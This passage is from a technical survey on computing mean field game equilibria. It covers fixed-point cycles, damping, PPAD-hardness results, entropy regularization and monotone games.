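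### A two-cycle in a model of capacity competition

Light also finds a cycle in a standard industry model. A firm's capacity x is a whole number from 0 to 39, and the firm always produces at capacity. The price is α − m, where α is the demand intercept and m is average production, so the firm earns x(α − m) before investment costs. It invests an amount a between 0.05 and 1, in steps of 0.05, at a cost of 150a³. Investment adds one unit of capacity with probability a/(1 + a), and depreciation independently removes one with probability 0.51. The discount factor is 0.98. Light also gives firms a very small bonus for randomizing (temperature 0.0001), which turns jumps in the policy into steep but continuous changes.

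A higher m lowers the price, so capacity is worth less, firms invest less, and the long-run average capacity F(m) falls. The fall can be large because growth and depreciation nearly balance. Even a firm that invests the maximum gains a unit with probability 0.245 and loses one with probability 0.255. If all firms invested 0.90 at every capacity, average capacity would settle at about 6.3, compared with about 9.4 if they invested 0.95 and about 14.4 if they invested 1. A single step on the investment grid can therefore move the average by three to five units.

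With α = 50, Light finds the equilibrium, m = 8.727, by bisection. Fixed-point iteration does not reach it from starting values of 7, 10 or 12. Each run ends in the same two-cycle, in which a conjecture of 8.210 produces 8.910 and a conjecture of 8.910 produces 8.210. The absolute residual is 0.70 at both points, about 8 percent of average production.

Light measures the steepness of F near the equilibrium with the difference quotient |F(8.75) − F(8.70)| / 0.05 = 9.44. A contraction would keep this ratio below one. Between the cycle's two points, 8.210 and 8.910, F falls by 0.70, and 0.47 of that fall occurs between 8.70 and 8.75. Over the rest of the range the average slope is only about −0.35. So F looks like a staircase with gently sloping treads, and the equilibrium is on a steep riser. The investment grid is probably the cause, because at such a low temperature nearly all firms with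 a given capacity switch to the next investment level at the same price. Light proves that with continuous investment, the optimal policy is unique and varies continuously with m.

When F is continuous and decreasing on a bounded interval, the iteration can end only at an equilibrium or in a two-cycle. Applying F twice gives an increasing map, and under an increasing map a sequence that starts by rising keeps rising and one that starts by falling keeps falling. Because the interval is bounded, the sequence of every second guess therefore converges.

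A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds would report average production of 8.21 or 8.91, depending on whether that number is even or odd. This error would distort the comparisons economists build such models to make. With α = 45, the equilibrium is 6.798, so raising the intercept from 45 to 50 increases average production by 1.93. If a point of the cycle were used instead of the equilibrium at α = 50, the estimated increase would be 1.41 or 2.11. Averaging the two points does not help much, since their midpoint is 8.56 and the equilibrium is about 8.73.

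### Local and global behavior

The case α = 45 shows that the iteration can converge even when the map is not a contraction. Payoffs depend only on α − m, so lowering the intercept by 5 shifts the response curve 5 units to the left. The steep riser now lies between 3.70 and 3.75, with the same quotient of 9.44, so the map is still not a contraction. Iteration from 7 nevertheless converges to 6.798, because the equilibrium is now on a gentler part of the curve and the guesses stay away from the riser.

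If a guess differs from an equilibrium m* by a small error e, then F(m* + e) ≈ m* + F′(m*)e, so each round multiplies the error by about the slope F′(m*). The errors shrink if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grow if it is outside that range. When the slope is negative, the guesses alternate between the two sides of the equilibrium.

A contraction condition restricts every pair of conjectures, including those the iteration never visits, so the iteration can converge even when the condition fails. But convergence from one start does not imply convergence from all starts. If a decreasing response curve is shallow at the equilibrium and steep on both sides, nearby guesses can converge while distant ones end in a cycle.

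This is a problem in practice because a modeler does not know the slope at the equilibrium before finding it. A program may also work well at one parameter value and fail at the next. In this model, the cases α = 45 and α = 50 are economically similar, but their equilibria fall on different parts of the staircase.

### Damping

A common remedy is to take only part of each step. With a damping weight w between 0 and 1, the update is

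m_{t+1} = (1 − w) m_t + w F(m_t).

This map has the same fixed points as F, but its slope is 1 − w + wF′(m). Near an equilibrium, errors therefore shrink if

|1 − w + wF′(m*)| < 1.

Since 1 − w + wF′ equals 1 − w(1 − F′), the condition is equivalent to 0 < w(1 − F′) < 2. If the slope F′ is below one, every positive weight below 2/(1 − F′) satisfies it. In the two-state example the slope is −1, so any positive weight below 1 works, and w = 1/2 reaches the even split in one round.

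Light modifies the example to show that this remedy has limits. Players now move to state 2 with probability (1 + k)/2 − km, cut off at 0 and 1. The even split is still the equilibrium, but the slope there is −k, so the weight must be below 2/(1 + k). Half-steps fail once k reaches 3. With k = 4, they end in a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3. Undamped iteration would alternate between 0 and 1, so half-steps only shrink the cycle. A weight of 0.3 removes it. A small enough weight works for any given k, but no single weight works for every k.

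In the capacity model with α = 50, a slope of −9.44 at the equilibrium would require a weight below 0.19. The actual slope at 8.727 may be steeper, because −9.44 is an average over a short interval. A cautious modeler will therefore choose a smaller weight, but the computation will take longer. Where F is nearly flat, each round multiplies the error by about 1 − w, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 rounds at w = 0.1 and 687 at w = 0.01. Each round requires solving a dynamic program and computing an invariant distribution.

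If F jumps at the equilibrium, no fixed weight w is small enough to make damped iteration converge. In the epidemic model of the previous sections, F drops from 0.354 to 0 at an infected share of 0.274. Damped iteration from a positive start eventually keeps moving within a band of width 0.354w around this threshold. At w = 0.1, the infected share stays between 0.247 and 0.282, which may be accurate enough for the aggregate. But all susceptible players socialize in some rounds and none do in others, so the policy never settles at the equilibrium mixture.

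### Congestion and herding

Guo and Laurière use a one-period game to show when damping helps. Players choose between two actions, and p is the share that chooses action 1. In the congestion version, the reward for an action falls by c times the share of players who choose it. Players respond to p with a logit rule at temperature λ, so the new share is

B(p) = exp(r₁(p)/λ) / [exp(r₁(p)/λ) + exp(r₀(p)/λ)],

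where r₁ and r₀ are the rewards of the two actions. The slope of B lies between −c/(2λ) and 0. Any weight below 2/(1 + c/(2λ)), and no greater than 1, therefore turns the damped update into a contraction, and it converges from every start. (Guo and Laurière also prove a more general version for residuals that are strongly monotone, a condition that belongs with the monotone games discussed later.)

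In the herding version, the reward for an action rises by c times its share, which reverses the sign of the slope. If the two actions are otherwise equally good, the even split is an equilibrium with slope c/(2λ). When c is greater than 2λ, this slope exceeds one, and so does the damped slope 1 − w + wc/(2λ) for every positive w.

When c = 3λ, the slope at the even split is −1.5 with congestion and +1.5 with herding. With congestion, undamped iteration eventually alternates between shares of about 7 and 93 percent, but damped iteration with any weight below 0.8 converges to the even split. With herding, iteration that starts at 51 percent moves away from the even split and ends near 93 percent, and a smaller weight only slows this movement.

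The herding iteration does find an equilibrium, at either 7 or 93 percent. It misses the equilibrium at the even split, which is the tipping point between starts that lead to 7 percent and starts that lead to 93 percent. In a model with one aggregate and a continuous F, an interior equilibrium where F has a slope above one always has other equilibria on both sides. The residual is positive just below that equilibrium and negative just above it, so by the sign argument that proves existence in one dimension, it must reach zero again on each side.

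Models with one aggregate are a favorable case for damping. If F has Lipschitz constant K and the weight is at most 1/(1 + K), the damped map is nondecreasing, so the guesses move in one direction and converge to an equilibrium from any start. Light writes that slowing down the iteration "does not resolve the issue", which is right for a weight fixed in advance but too pessimistic for one chosen to fit the model. In practice, modelers rarely know K, and at a low temperature it can be so large that the iteration barely moves.

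This argument fails with two or more aggregates, because the guesses no longer have to move along a line. Suppose that the response doubles every small deviation from equilibrium and rotates it by 45 degrees, and that a cutoff keeps the aggregates inside a disc. The center is then the only equilibrium. The rotated deviation's component in the original direction is 1.41 times as long as the original deviation, so a damped step with any fixed weight lengthens small deviations, and the equilibrium is unstable.

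### What a general method would have to do

A method that solved every mean field game would also find a fixed point of any continuous map G from distributions to distributions. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a point exists. Given G, we can construct a game with one action in which each player draws her next state from G(s), where s is the population distribution, regardless of her current state. The equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points of G. Light's two-state examples have this form.

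Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. A method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. NP, the best-known class of hard problems, is about whether a solution exists, but here the existence theorems already guarantee one. In 1994 Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for search problems that always have a solution by the same argument as a puzzle called End-of-the-Line.

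The puzzle concerns a network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link coming in and at most one going out. The network therefore consists of separate chains and loops, plus isolated nodes. Given a node where a chain starts, the task is to find another node where a chain starts or ends. One must exist, because the given chain is finite and so has an end. The task is difficult because the network has 2^n nodes and is described only by two short programs, which compute the next node and the previous node. With n = 100 there are about 10^30 nodes, so following the chain could take longer than the age of the universe. An efficient method would have to find a shortcut by analyzing the two programs.

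PPAD contains every search problem that can be translated into this puzzle in polynomial time, including the problem of finding an approximate fixed point. The translation divides the space into small cells and labels each corner with the direction in which the map moves it. The labels define a chain of neighboring cells that ends at a cell whose corners move in directions that nearly cancel out, so that cell is close to an approximate fixed point. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if the puzzle can also be translated into it in polynomial time, so an efficient method for one PPAD-complete problem would lead to efficient methods for every problem in PPAD.

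Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) traces how researchers extended this hardness to coarser approximations. In 2006 they proved it for errors that shrink exponentially with the number of actions, and then for errors that shrink only polynomially. In 2015 Rubinstein obtained a hardness result for a constant error. These results show intractability only if some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm, which most researchers believe but no one has proved. Liu (2026) assumes a stronger version of this conjecture in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*.

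### The hardness of mean field equilibria

Yardim and colleagues prove that computing a mean field equilibrium is PPAD-complete when rewards and transitions are assumed only to be Lipschitz. This holds even in the narrower class where rewards and transition probabilities are calculated from the population shares using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maxima and minima.

In stationary games, consistency alone makes the problem hard. It requires finding a population distribution that a given policy leaves unchanged, up to an error of ε/|S| in each state, where |S| is the number of states. For some fixed ε, this is PPAD-complete even with a single action. Solving linear equations, as in the five-step map, is not enough because the transition probabilities depend on the unknown distribution.

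The proof turns a circuit into a population. The circuit has V gates, and each gate sets a value between 0 and 1. A gate can set a constant, compute a weighted sum of two other values (cut off at 0 and 1), or compare two values. Because the wiring may contain loops, we can't evaluate the gates in order and must find values that satisfy all of them at once. Rubinstein showed that finding such values to within some constant error is PPAD-complete.

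Yardim and colleagues create one state for each gate and one base state. A gate's value is the share of the population in its state multiplied by 8V, where V is the number of gates. Players in a gate's state return to the base state after one period. From there, they move to each gate's state with a probability that depends on the shares in that gate's input states, chosen so that the inflow represents the gate's correct output. Suppose one of 100 gates averages two inputs with values 0.8 and 0.4. The shares in the input states are 0.001 and 0.0005, and the inflow to the gate's own state is 0.00075, which represents 0.6. The distribution stays constant only if every gate's value agrees with its inputs, so an invariant distribution is a solution of the circuit.

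This construction explains the accuracy in the theorem. Each gate's state holds at most 1/(8V) of the population, so the permitted error per state must shrink as the circuit grows, or the gates' values would become unreadable. The theorem does not cover methods that allow a fixed error per state as the number of states grows.

In finite-horizon games, finding a policy with exploitability at most ε/|S| is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, even with only two decision dates and transitions that do not depend on the population. The mean field approximation works well in games with such transitions, so an equilibrium can be a good approximation to the finite game and still be hard to compute.

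The problem remains hard even when rewards are linear functions of the population shares. The proof encodes a two-player game as a mean field game. Half of the population starts in a state that represents the first player, and the other half in a state that represents the second. Each person's first action takes her to a state that represents one of that player's strategies. At the second date, she receives the expected payoff of her strategy against the strategies chosen by the other half, which is linear in the shares. An equilibrium of the mean field game is then an equilibrium of the two-player game. In this version, the required accuracy ε is part of the input instead of a constant, so a method whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε remains possible.

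The two-player construction also shows why a large population of identical people does not make the problem easier. Their rewards and opportunities depend on their states, so with enough states the population can divide into groups that act as different players.

### Anonymity, symmetry and accuracy

Later work shows how far anonymity and symmetry help in games with finitely many players. Liu studies games without states in which n players have different payoff functions but care only about how many others choose each strategy. With a fixed number of strategies, polynomial-time methods can reach any error that shrinks more slowly than 1/n by a fixed power, such as n^(−0.9). Liu proves that no polynomial-time method can reach an error of 1/n, even with only three strategies, if End-of-the-Line takes exponential time. At exponentially small errors, the problem is PPAD-complete even with two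 strategies. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) had proved this with seven strategies.

These are not mean field games, but the role of accuracy here is relevant to mean field games. A mean field equilibrium typically matches the finite game only up to an error of order 1/√N. In anonymous games with few strategies, that accuracy is well within the range where equilibria can be computed efficiently, and the problem becomes hard only at a precision finer than the approximation can justify. It is less clear whether the same holds for mean field games with many states, because the exploitability allowed in the two-date result depends on the number of states, not the number of players.

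An anonymous game is symmetric if its players also share the same payoff function, and when such a game has few strategies, a polynomial-time method finds an exact equilibrium. For games in general, however, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is PPAD-complete.

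The problem is also hard with few players. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that, for some constant error, computing approximate stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as End-of-the-Line), even in games with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. The result requires the policies to be nearly optimal from every state. The mean field approach greatly reduces the number of states, but finding a fixed point remains difficult.

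### Why structure matters

If the conjecture about PPAD is right, every polynomial-time method fails on some mean field games. An efficient method must therefore rely on a property that the hard games lack. The circuit games, for example, need a separate population share for every gate, so the number of aggregates that matter grows with the size of the model. The capacity model has 40 states but only one aggregate, and Light solves it in about three seconds.

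Contraction and monotonicity are the two main properties in the literature on computation, according to *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026). *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (2024) argues that contraction usually holds only with so much regularization that players choose almost at random, so the resulting equilibrium reveals little about the original game. It instead proposes an algorithm for a class of herding games that need not have a unique equilibrium. For monotone finite-horizon games, *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) gives a tractable algorithm that requires neither contraction nor regularization.

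The hardness theorems describe how the worst case grows with the size of the model, and their proofs use games built to imitate circuits and two-player games. They do not show that any particular economic model is difficult, but a model with ordinary-looking ingredients can still be hard. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) studies firms that choose how much to deliver to several markets. For each case that has a polynomial-time method, it proves that computing an approximate equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard at the next degree up, even with a fixed demand function that is concave and never increases with quantity.

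## Smoothing the best response with entropy

Entropy regularization removes the jumps in the best response by adding a bonus for randomizing to the players' objective. Players then shift probability between actions gradually as payoffs change. If the bonus is small, the equilibrium of the modified game is nearly optimal for players in the original game, but plain fixed-point iteration often needs a large bonus to converge.

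### The regularized Bellman equation

Fix the interaction m and a state x, and let q(a) be the payoff from action a, that is, today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state. An ordinary player takes the action with the largest q(a). A regularized player chooses probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ_a π(a) q(a) + λ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a).

The entropy H is zero when the player is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, log A, when she chooses uniformly among all A actions. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must not change the objective, so q(a) − λ log π(a) has to be the same for every action. This gives the logit policy

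π(a) = exp(q(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/λ).

Substituting it back gives the maximum, λ log Σ_a exp(q(a)/λ), and therefore a new Bellman equation:

V(x) = λ log Σ_a exp( { r(x, a, m) + β Σ_y P(y | x, a, m) V(y) } / λ )

This log-sum-exp lies between the largest q(a) and the largest q(a) plus λ log A, so it approaches the ordinary maximum as λ goes to zero. Its derivative with respect to q(a) is π(a). Since the probabilities sum to one, changing every payoff by at most d changes the log-sum-exp by at most d. So the right-hand side is still a β-contraction at any temperature, and the dynamic program is as easy to solve as before.

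The policy now varies continuously with the payoffs q(a). *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) shows that the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most 1/λ times the largest change in any q(a). If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the population, the payoffs and the policy do too. The theorem that rules out contraction for a finite set of policies no longer applies, because the logit rule can select infinitely many.

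The table shows this effect in the epidemic from the earlier sections. It gives the equilibrium in which the disease persists and the probability that a susceptible player socializes when the infected share is below and above 0.274, where the unregularized best response jumps.

| λ | Socialize at m = 0.25 | Socialize at m = 0.30 | Equilibrium infected share | Exploitability in the original game |
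|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.274 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.200 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.082 | 0.88 |

### What a small temperature costs

The last column has a simple upper bound. Against a fixed population, the logit policy has the highest sum of reward and entropy bonus. Another policy can therefore earn more reward only if it collects a smaller bonus. The bonus is between 0 and λ log A each period, so a player who deviates gains at most

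λ log(A) / (1 − β).

In the epidemic this bound is 0.07 at λ = 0.01 and 6.9 at λ = 1, several times the actual exploitability. The bound can still be very small. In Light's capacity model, with λ = 0.0001, 20 investment levels and β = 0.98, it is 0.0001 × 3.0/0.02, or about 0.015, while the average firm's revenue is about 360 per period.

Smoothing makes the equilibrium map continuous, with negligible loss. Methods like bisection then work, because they only require the residual to change sign without jumping over zero. But continuity does not guarantee that fixed-point iteration converges, as the two-cycle in the capacity model showed.

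(The bound concerns payoffs, not the population. At λ = 0.1, a player in the epidemic can gain only 0.21 by deviating, but the infected share is 7 percentage points below its true equilibrium value.)

### What contraction costs

Plain iteration usually needs a much higher temperature to be a contraction. Suppose a game has one state and two actions, and the reward for an action falls by 10 times the share of players who choose it. As in the congestion game of the previous section, the slope of the logit response is at most 10/(2λ) in absolute value and reaches this value at an even split, so contraction requires λ above 5.

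At λ = 5, players choose the better of two actions only 55 percent of the time when it is better by 1. It would have to be better by 11 for them to choose it 90 percent of the time, but the two rewards in this game never differ by more than 10.

With damping, the iteration converges at a tenth of the temperature that smoothing alone needs. At λ = 0.5 the slope is at most 10 in absolute value, so any damping weight below 0.18 gives convergence.

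If rewards rise with the share instead, regularization can also remove equilibria. The original herding game has three: everyone takes the first action, everyone takes the second, or the population splits evenly. For λ above 5, only the even split remains, although it is the tipping point between the other two and probably the least likely outcome in practice. The even split is also an exact equilibrium of the original game, so its exploitability is zero, and measuring exploitability does not reveal that the other two are missing.

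The effect of the temperature λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes behavior in the same way as dividing λ by ten, so λ = 5 can't be called high or low without knowing that scale.

### Updating the prior

Cui and Koeppl studied this trade-off for finite-horizon games. They use a slightly more general bonus, which rewards players for staying close to a prior policy p₀ instead of the uniform one. The logit policy then becomes

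π(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(q(a)/λ).

They also test a variant, known as a Boltzmann policy, that computes q from the ordinary Bellman equation and smooths only the choice of action. Both variants have an equilibrium at every positive temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, these equilibria become approximate Nash equilibria of the game with enough players.

With a uniform prior, they prove that iteration is a contraction if

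λ > A(A − 1) K_Q K_Ψ / 2,

where K_Q bounds how strongly the action payoffs respond to the population and K_Ψ how strongly the population responds to the policy. The factor A(A − 1)/2 equals 1 for two actions and 190 for twenty. This growth comes from their estimate of the logit rule's sensitivity, since the bound of Akbaş and colleagues does not depend on the number of actions.

Their simplest test is a left-or-right game in which the penalty for crowding is twice as large on the right as on the left, so two thirds of the players go left in equilibrium. The theorem guarantees convergence for λ above 1, but in the experiment the iteration converged for λ above about 0.7. The slope at the fixed point passes −1 at λ = 0.73. At λ = 1, only 57 percent of players go left, and a player can gain 0.12 by deviating, compared with 0.25 when everyone chooses a side with equal probability.

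Updating the prior can remove this bias. Once the iteration converges, its policy becomes the new prior and the iteration restarts. In the left-or-right game at λ = 1, the share on the left rises from 0.500 to 0.571, then 0.611, then 0.634, and each further update removes about 40 percent of the remaining error. If an update leaves the policy unchanged, the factor exp(q(a)/λ) must be the same for every action in use, so players are indifferent between these actions. If the prior gives every action some probability, as the method requires, this policy is an exact equilibrium of the original game. Cui and Koeppl's scheme found the exact equilibrium at a fixed temperature in this game and in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

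However, the guarantee weakens as updates make the prior less uniform, because the required temperature grows with the square of the ratio between the prior's largest and smallest probabilities. At the exact left-or-right equilibrium this ratio is 2, so the theorem requires λ above 4. The iteration still converges there at λ = 1, but in an epidemic game with 50 dates and 60 percent of the population infected at the start, updating the prior at a fixed temperature did not converge within at least 1,000 iterations. Cui and Koeppl therefore raised the temperature by a constant factor after every 100 iterations. This reduced exploitability to about 0.068, compared with about 0.281 for the best result with a uniform prior. At low temperatures, the iteration in the epidemic game ended in a cycle. Some policies in such cycles had lower exploitability than the converged ones, but there was no rule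 for deciding when to stop.

Regularization failed in the largest test, in which taxis carry passengers around a small grid for 100 periods. This game has about 134 million (2^27) states, so a neural network had to learn the action payoffs from simulation. Most states require one specific action, and the uniform prior has an exploitability of about 35. Cui and Koeppl found no temperature at which the algorithm both converged and performed well. They suggest that a better prior would help, but did not try one because every update requires a new series of computationally intensive learning runs.

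### Long horizons

In finite-horizon games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, a high enough temperature always gives contraction, because the initial distribution is fixed and the conjecture affects the resulting population only through the policy, which approaches the prior as λ grows. But the temperature needed can grow with the horizon, since over a longer horizon a change in the population affects more future rewards and a change in the policy has more time to move the population.

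*Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* gives a condition that avoids this dependence. Players jump between finitely many states at rates that depend on their actions and the population. Let B be twice the highest rate at which a player can leave a state, L the sensitivity of the jump rates to the population, and δ the discount rate. The condition has two parts:

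δ > 2B + 2L and λ > BC / (√(δ − B − 2L) − √B)².

Here C = L_c + L(G + 2M/(δ − B)), where L_c measures how sensitive the running costs are to the population, M bounds those costs, and G is the spread of the terminal costs. If both parts of the condition hold, each round multiplies a time-weighted distance between policies by at most the temperature threshold divided by λ. When λ is twice the threshold, each round at least halves the distance. The same condition, with G removed, also covers the infinite horizon.

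If jump rates do not depend on the population, with B = 0.3 and δ = 1.5, the threshold is simply L_c. This looks moderate, but the requirement on δ is severe. Since B is twice the highest exit rate, the discount rate must exceed four times that rate. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, even a player in the least stable state would have to stay there for more than 80 years on average. The result therefore suits players who care almost only about the present. For a given short horizon, the paper derives a weaker condition. In its numerical check, the contraction factor is 0.39 at a horizon of 5 and 0.56 at 10, and it approaches 0.71 for long horizons. (The check sets B to 0.3 and B + 2L to 0.2, which no game can satisfy, so it tests only the formula.)

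### Average reward

In some models, players maximize their long-run average reward without discounting. The Bellman equation then determines payoffs only up to an added constant, and there is no discount factor β to shrink errors. Akbaş and colleagues measure errors by their span, the largest value minus the smallest, which doesn't change when a constant is added. They assume that the next-period distributions for all states, actions and populations share a common part with total probability ε. Because of this overlap, each application of the regularized Bellman equation multiplies the span of the error by at most 1 − ε, so errors shrink without discounting.

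The map from one period's population to the next then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

K₁ + K₁C_Q/(2λ) + 1 − ε, with C_Q = (2L₁/ε)(1 + K₁/ε).

K₁ bounds how much transition probabilities change with the state, the action and the population, and L₁ does the same for rewards. The first term is the direct effect of the population on transitions, the middle term is the effect through the policy, and 1 − ε is the part of the old difference that persists. Only the middle term shrinks as λ rises. The map is therefore guaranteed to be a contraction if K₁ < ε and

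λ > K₁L₁(ε + K₁) / [ε²(ε − K₁)].

Each round then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most the factor above. In the paper's example, users of a network choose between a reliable, expensive route and a cheap one that gets worse with congestion. With K₁ = 0.20 and ε = 0.68, the threshold is 0.793. Setting λ = 2 gives a factor of 0.71, and the iteration converged in 20 rounds. At that temperature, the paper's bound on payoff differences implies that no user chooses either route with a probability above 0.81, however much better it is.

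When K₁ is close to zero, a very low temperature satisfies the theorem's condition, but when K₁ is at least ε, no temperature does. Akbaş and colleagues say that the equilibrium need not be unique when transitions depend too strongly on the population. The discounted epidemic shows why smoothing the policy cannot help. When nobody is infected, socializing is better by 0.3, so players socialize with a probability above one half at every temperature. The slope of the equilibrium map at zero is twice that probability, so it always exceeds one. Even so, at λ = 0.1 plain iteration converges to an infected share of 0.200 from any positive start.

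### Several populations and worst cases

*Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) applies regularization to games between several large populations. Each population is unsure how the others will move, so it maximizes its worst-case reward over all feasible paths of the others within a given distance of the expected path. Transitions do not depend on any population, and the reward is the sum of a term that depends on the other populations and a term that depends on the player's own.

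If the worst case covers every feasible path, the expected path of the other populations no longer matters. Iteration is then a contraction if λ exceeds L_j for every population j, where L_j is the sum over all dates of the sensitivity of rewards to the player's own population. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 and 20 dates, λ must exceed 10, and doubling the number of dates doubles this threshold. If the worst case covers only nearby paths, the set of paths changes with the conjecture, and the threshold rises to L_j + 2L_j^a Λ_j, where L_j^a measures the sensitivity to the other populations and Λ_j is a constant that depends on the permitted distance. This result also requires rewards to be linear in the other populations' distributions.

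Their experiments show that regularization can undermine the robustness that risk aversion is meant to provide. In a game where three populations chase one another on a 5 × 5 grid, they measured how much reward a policy loses in the worst tenth of random disturbances to the other populations' paths. The ordinary equilibrium, which has no risk aversion, lost 1.16, the risk-averse one lost 1.10, and the regularized risk-averse one lost 2.0. Jeloka and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the temperature of 1, which they needed for convergence but which made behavior too uniform. The theorem does not cover this game, because its rewards include the logarithm of a population share, which is not Lipschitz near zero. In their stock-trading example the difference was small, 22.16 against 22.09.

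### Is it still the same game?

Yardim and colleagues object that guarantees of this kind require heavy regularization, which biases the equilibrium. The examples show this bias. Setting λ = 1 lowers the epidemic's infected share from 27 percent to 8 percent and removes two of the herding game's three equilibria. An economist studying how a subsidy for staying at home changes infections would be modeling people who largely ignore the risk of infection.

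One reply is that real people do not optimize perfectly, so the regularized game may be the better model. Jeloka and colleagues describe their regularized equilibrium as a model of boundedly rational decisions. The regularized game can also describe fully rational players. Suppose each action's payoff includes a private random shock, drawn anew every period from an extreme-value distribution with scale λ. Players who always take the best action then appear to an observer to follow the logit policy, and the regularized Bellman equation gives their expected payoff up to a constant. This is the standard discrete-choice model in econometrics. It fits the Boltzmann variant less well, because players there randomize today but value the future as if they would never randomize again.

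This reply is convincing only if λ comes from evidence about behavior. Setting λ = 5 in the congestion game assumes that people choose the worse of two options almost half the time when the other is better by 1. If λ = 0.5 fits data on their choices better, the equilibrium at λ = 5 is wrong as a behavioral model too, and the modeler needs a method that converges at λ = 0.5.

A high temperature also makes the result depend on how the modeler lists the actions. If two options are equally good, players choose each half the time, but if the modeler lists one of them twice, players choose it two thirds of the time. Similarly, adding points at the upper end of an investment grid would raise average investment even though the firm's opportunities had hardly changed. A prior that divides the original weight between the duplicates corrects this, but the modeler then has to justify the prior as well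 as the temperature.

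## Averaging, mirror descent and ordered iteration in monotone games

Two properties make it possible to compute an MFE without a contraction or heavy regularization. Both are called "monotone", although they describe nearly opposite kinds of games. Lasry–Lions monotonicity is a congestion condition, meaning that rewards fall on average where the population grows, as in a game where drivers avoid busy roads. Strategic complementarity means that a higher population state makes each player want a higher state too, so the equilibrium map is increasing. This happens, for example, when firms want to adopt the most common technical standard.

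In congestion games, repeated best responses tend to overshoot, and most remedies average or accumulate information over many rounds. In games with complementarities, repeated best responses converge without averaging if they begin at a suitable starting point.

### The Lasry–Lions condition

In a finite-horizon game, let ρ_t(x, a) be the share of players who are in state x and take action a at date t. The collection of these shares, ρ, is the population's flow. Assume that transitions do not depend on the population, so that a policy gives a player the same flow whatever the others do. A player with flow ρ′ in a population with flow ρ then expects a total reward of

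⟨r(ρ), ρ′⟩ = Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a r_t(x, a, ρ_t) ρ′_t(x, a).

The Lasry–Lions condition is

⟨r(ρ) − r(ρ′), ρ − ρ′⟩ ≤ 0 for all flows ρ and ρ′.

Guo and Laurière require a strict inequality whenever the two flows differ, while the weak version allows equality. Their standard example is local congestion, where the reward is r⁰_t(x, a) − cρ_t(x, a) with c > 0. The left-hand side is then −c times the sum of the squared differences between the flows, which is negative unless the flows coincide.

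In this notation, any two equilibrium flows ρ and ρ′ satisfy ⟨r(ρ), ρ − ρ′⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨r(ρ′), ρ′ − ρ⟩ ≥ 0. The earlier uniqueness argument adds these inequalities, and their sum contradicts the strict condition unless ρ = ρ′. The argument would fail if transitions depended on the population, because a player who copied the other equilibrium's policy would not reproduce its flow. It also does not directly apply to a stationary MFE, because two stationary equilibria start from different distributions. The results on congestion games below therefore mostly concern finite horizons.

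The finite-horizon version of Light's capacity model satisfies the weak condition. Revenue is x(α − m), and investment and depreciation do not depend on m, so each date contributes −(m − m′)² to the sum. This term is zero when two populations have the same average capacity. All equilibria therefore have the same average production at every date, but the theorem allows their capacity distributions to differ.

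### Damping with a guarantee

Write Φ(ρ) for the flow that results when players respond to a conjectured flow ρ, and G(ρ) = ρ − Φ(ρ) for the residual. Guo and Laurière prove that damped iteration converges if there are constants κ > 0 and K such that

⟨G(ρ) − G(ρ′), ρ − ρ′⟩ ≥ κ‖ρ − ρ′‖² and ‖G(ρ) − G(ρ′)‖ ≤ K‖ρ − ρ′‖.

A damped step moves ρ to ρ − wG(ρ). Expanding the squared distance between two such steps and inserting the two inequalities shows that each round multiplies distances by at most

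√(1 − 2wκ + w²K²).

This factor is below one for every weight w below 2κ/K². The theorem applies to the discrete algorithm, and the last iterate converges at a geometric rate.

The first inequality holds under local congestion if c is the same everywhere. Let d and d′ be the optimal responses to ρ and ρ′. Since each is optimal against its own conjecture, ⟨r(ρ) − r(ρ′), d − d′⟩ ≥ 0. The difference in rewards is −c(ρ − ρ′), so ⟨ρ − ρ′, d − d′⟩ ≤ 0. This means that responses move against the conjecture on average, which gives κ = 1.

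The second inequality is the restrictive one. In the logit congestion game from the section on failures, the slope of the response reached −1.5, so K is 2.5 and the theorem allows weights below 0.32. The direct calculation for that game allowed weights up to 0.8. The theorem's limit is lower because it covers any number of dimensions. A best response that jumps has no finite K, so the theorem does not apply to it.

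### Fictitious play

Fictitious play replaces the fixed weight with one that shrinks. Brown proposed it for ordinary games in 1951, and Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play*, brought it to mean field games. Round k has three steps:

1. Compute a best response to the average of all past flows, with one backward pass through the Bellman equation.
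2. Run the population forward under that policy.
3. Add the new flow to the average with weight 1/k.

Recovering a policy from the average requires weighting each past policy, at each state, by the share of players it brings there. If one policy brings 90 percent of players to a junction and another brings 10 percent, the first gets nine times the weight at that junction.

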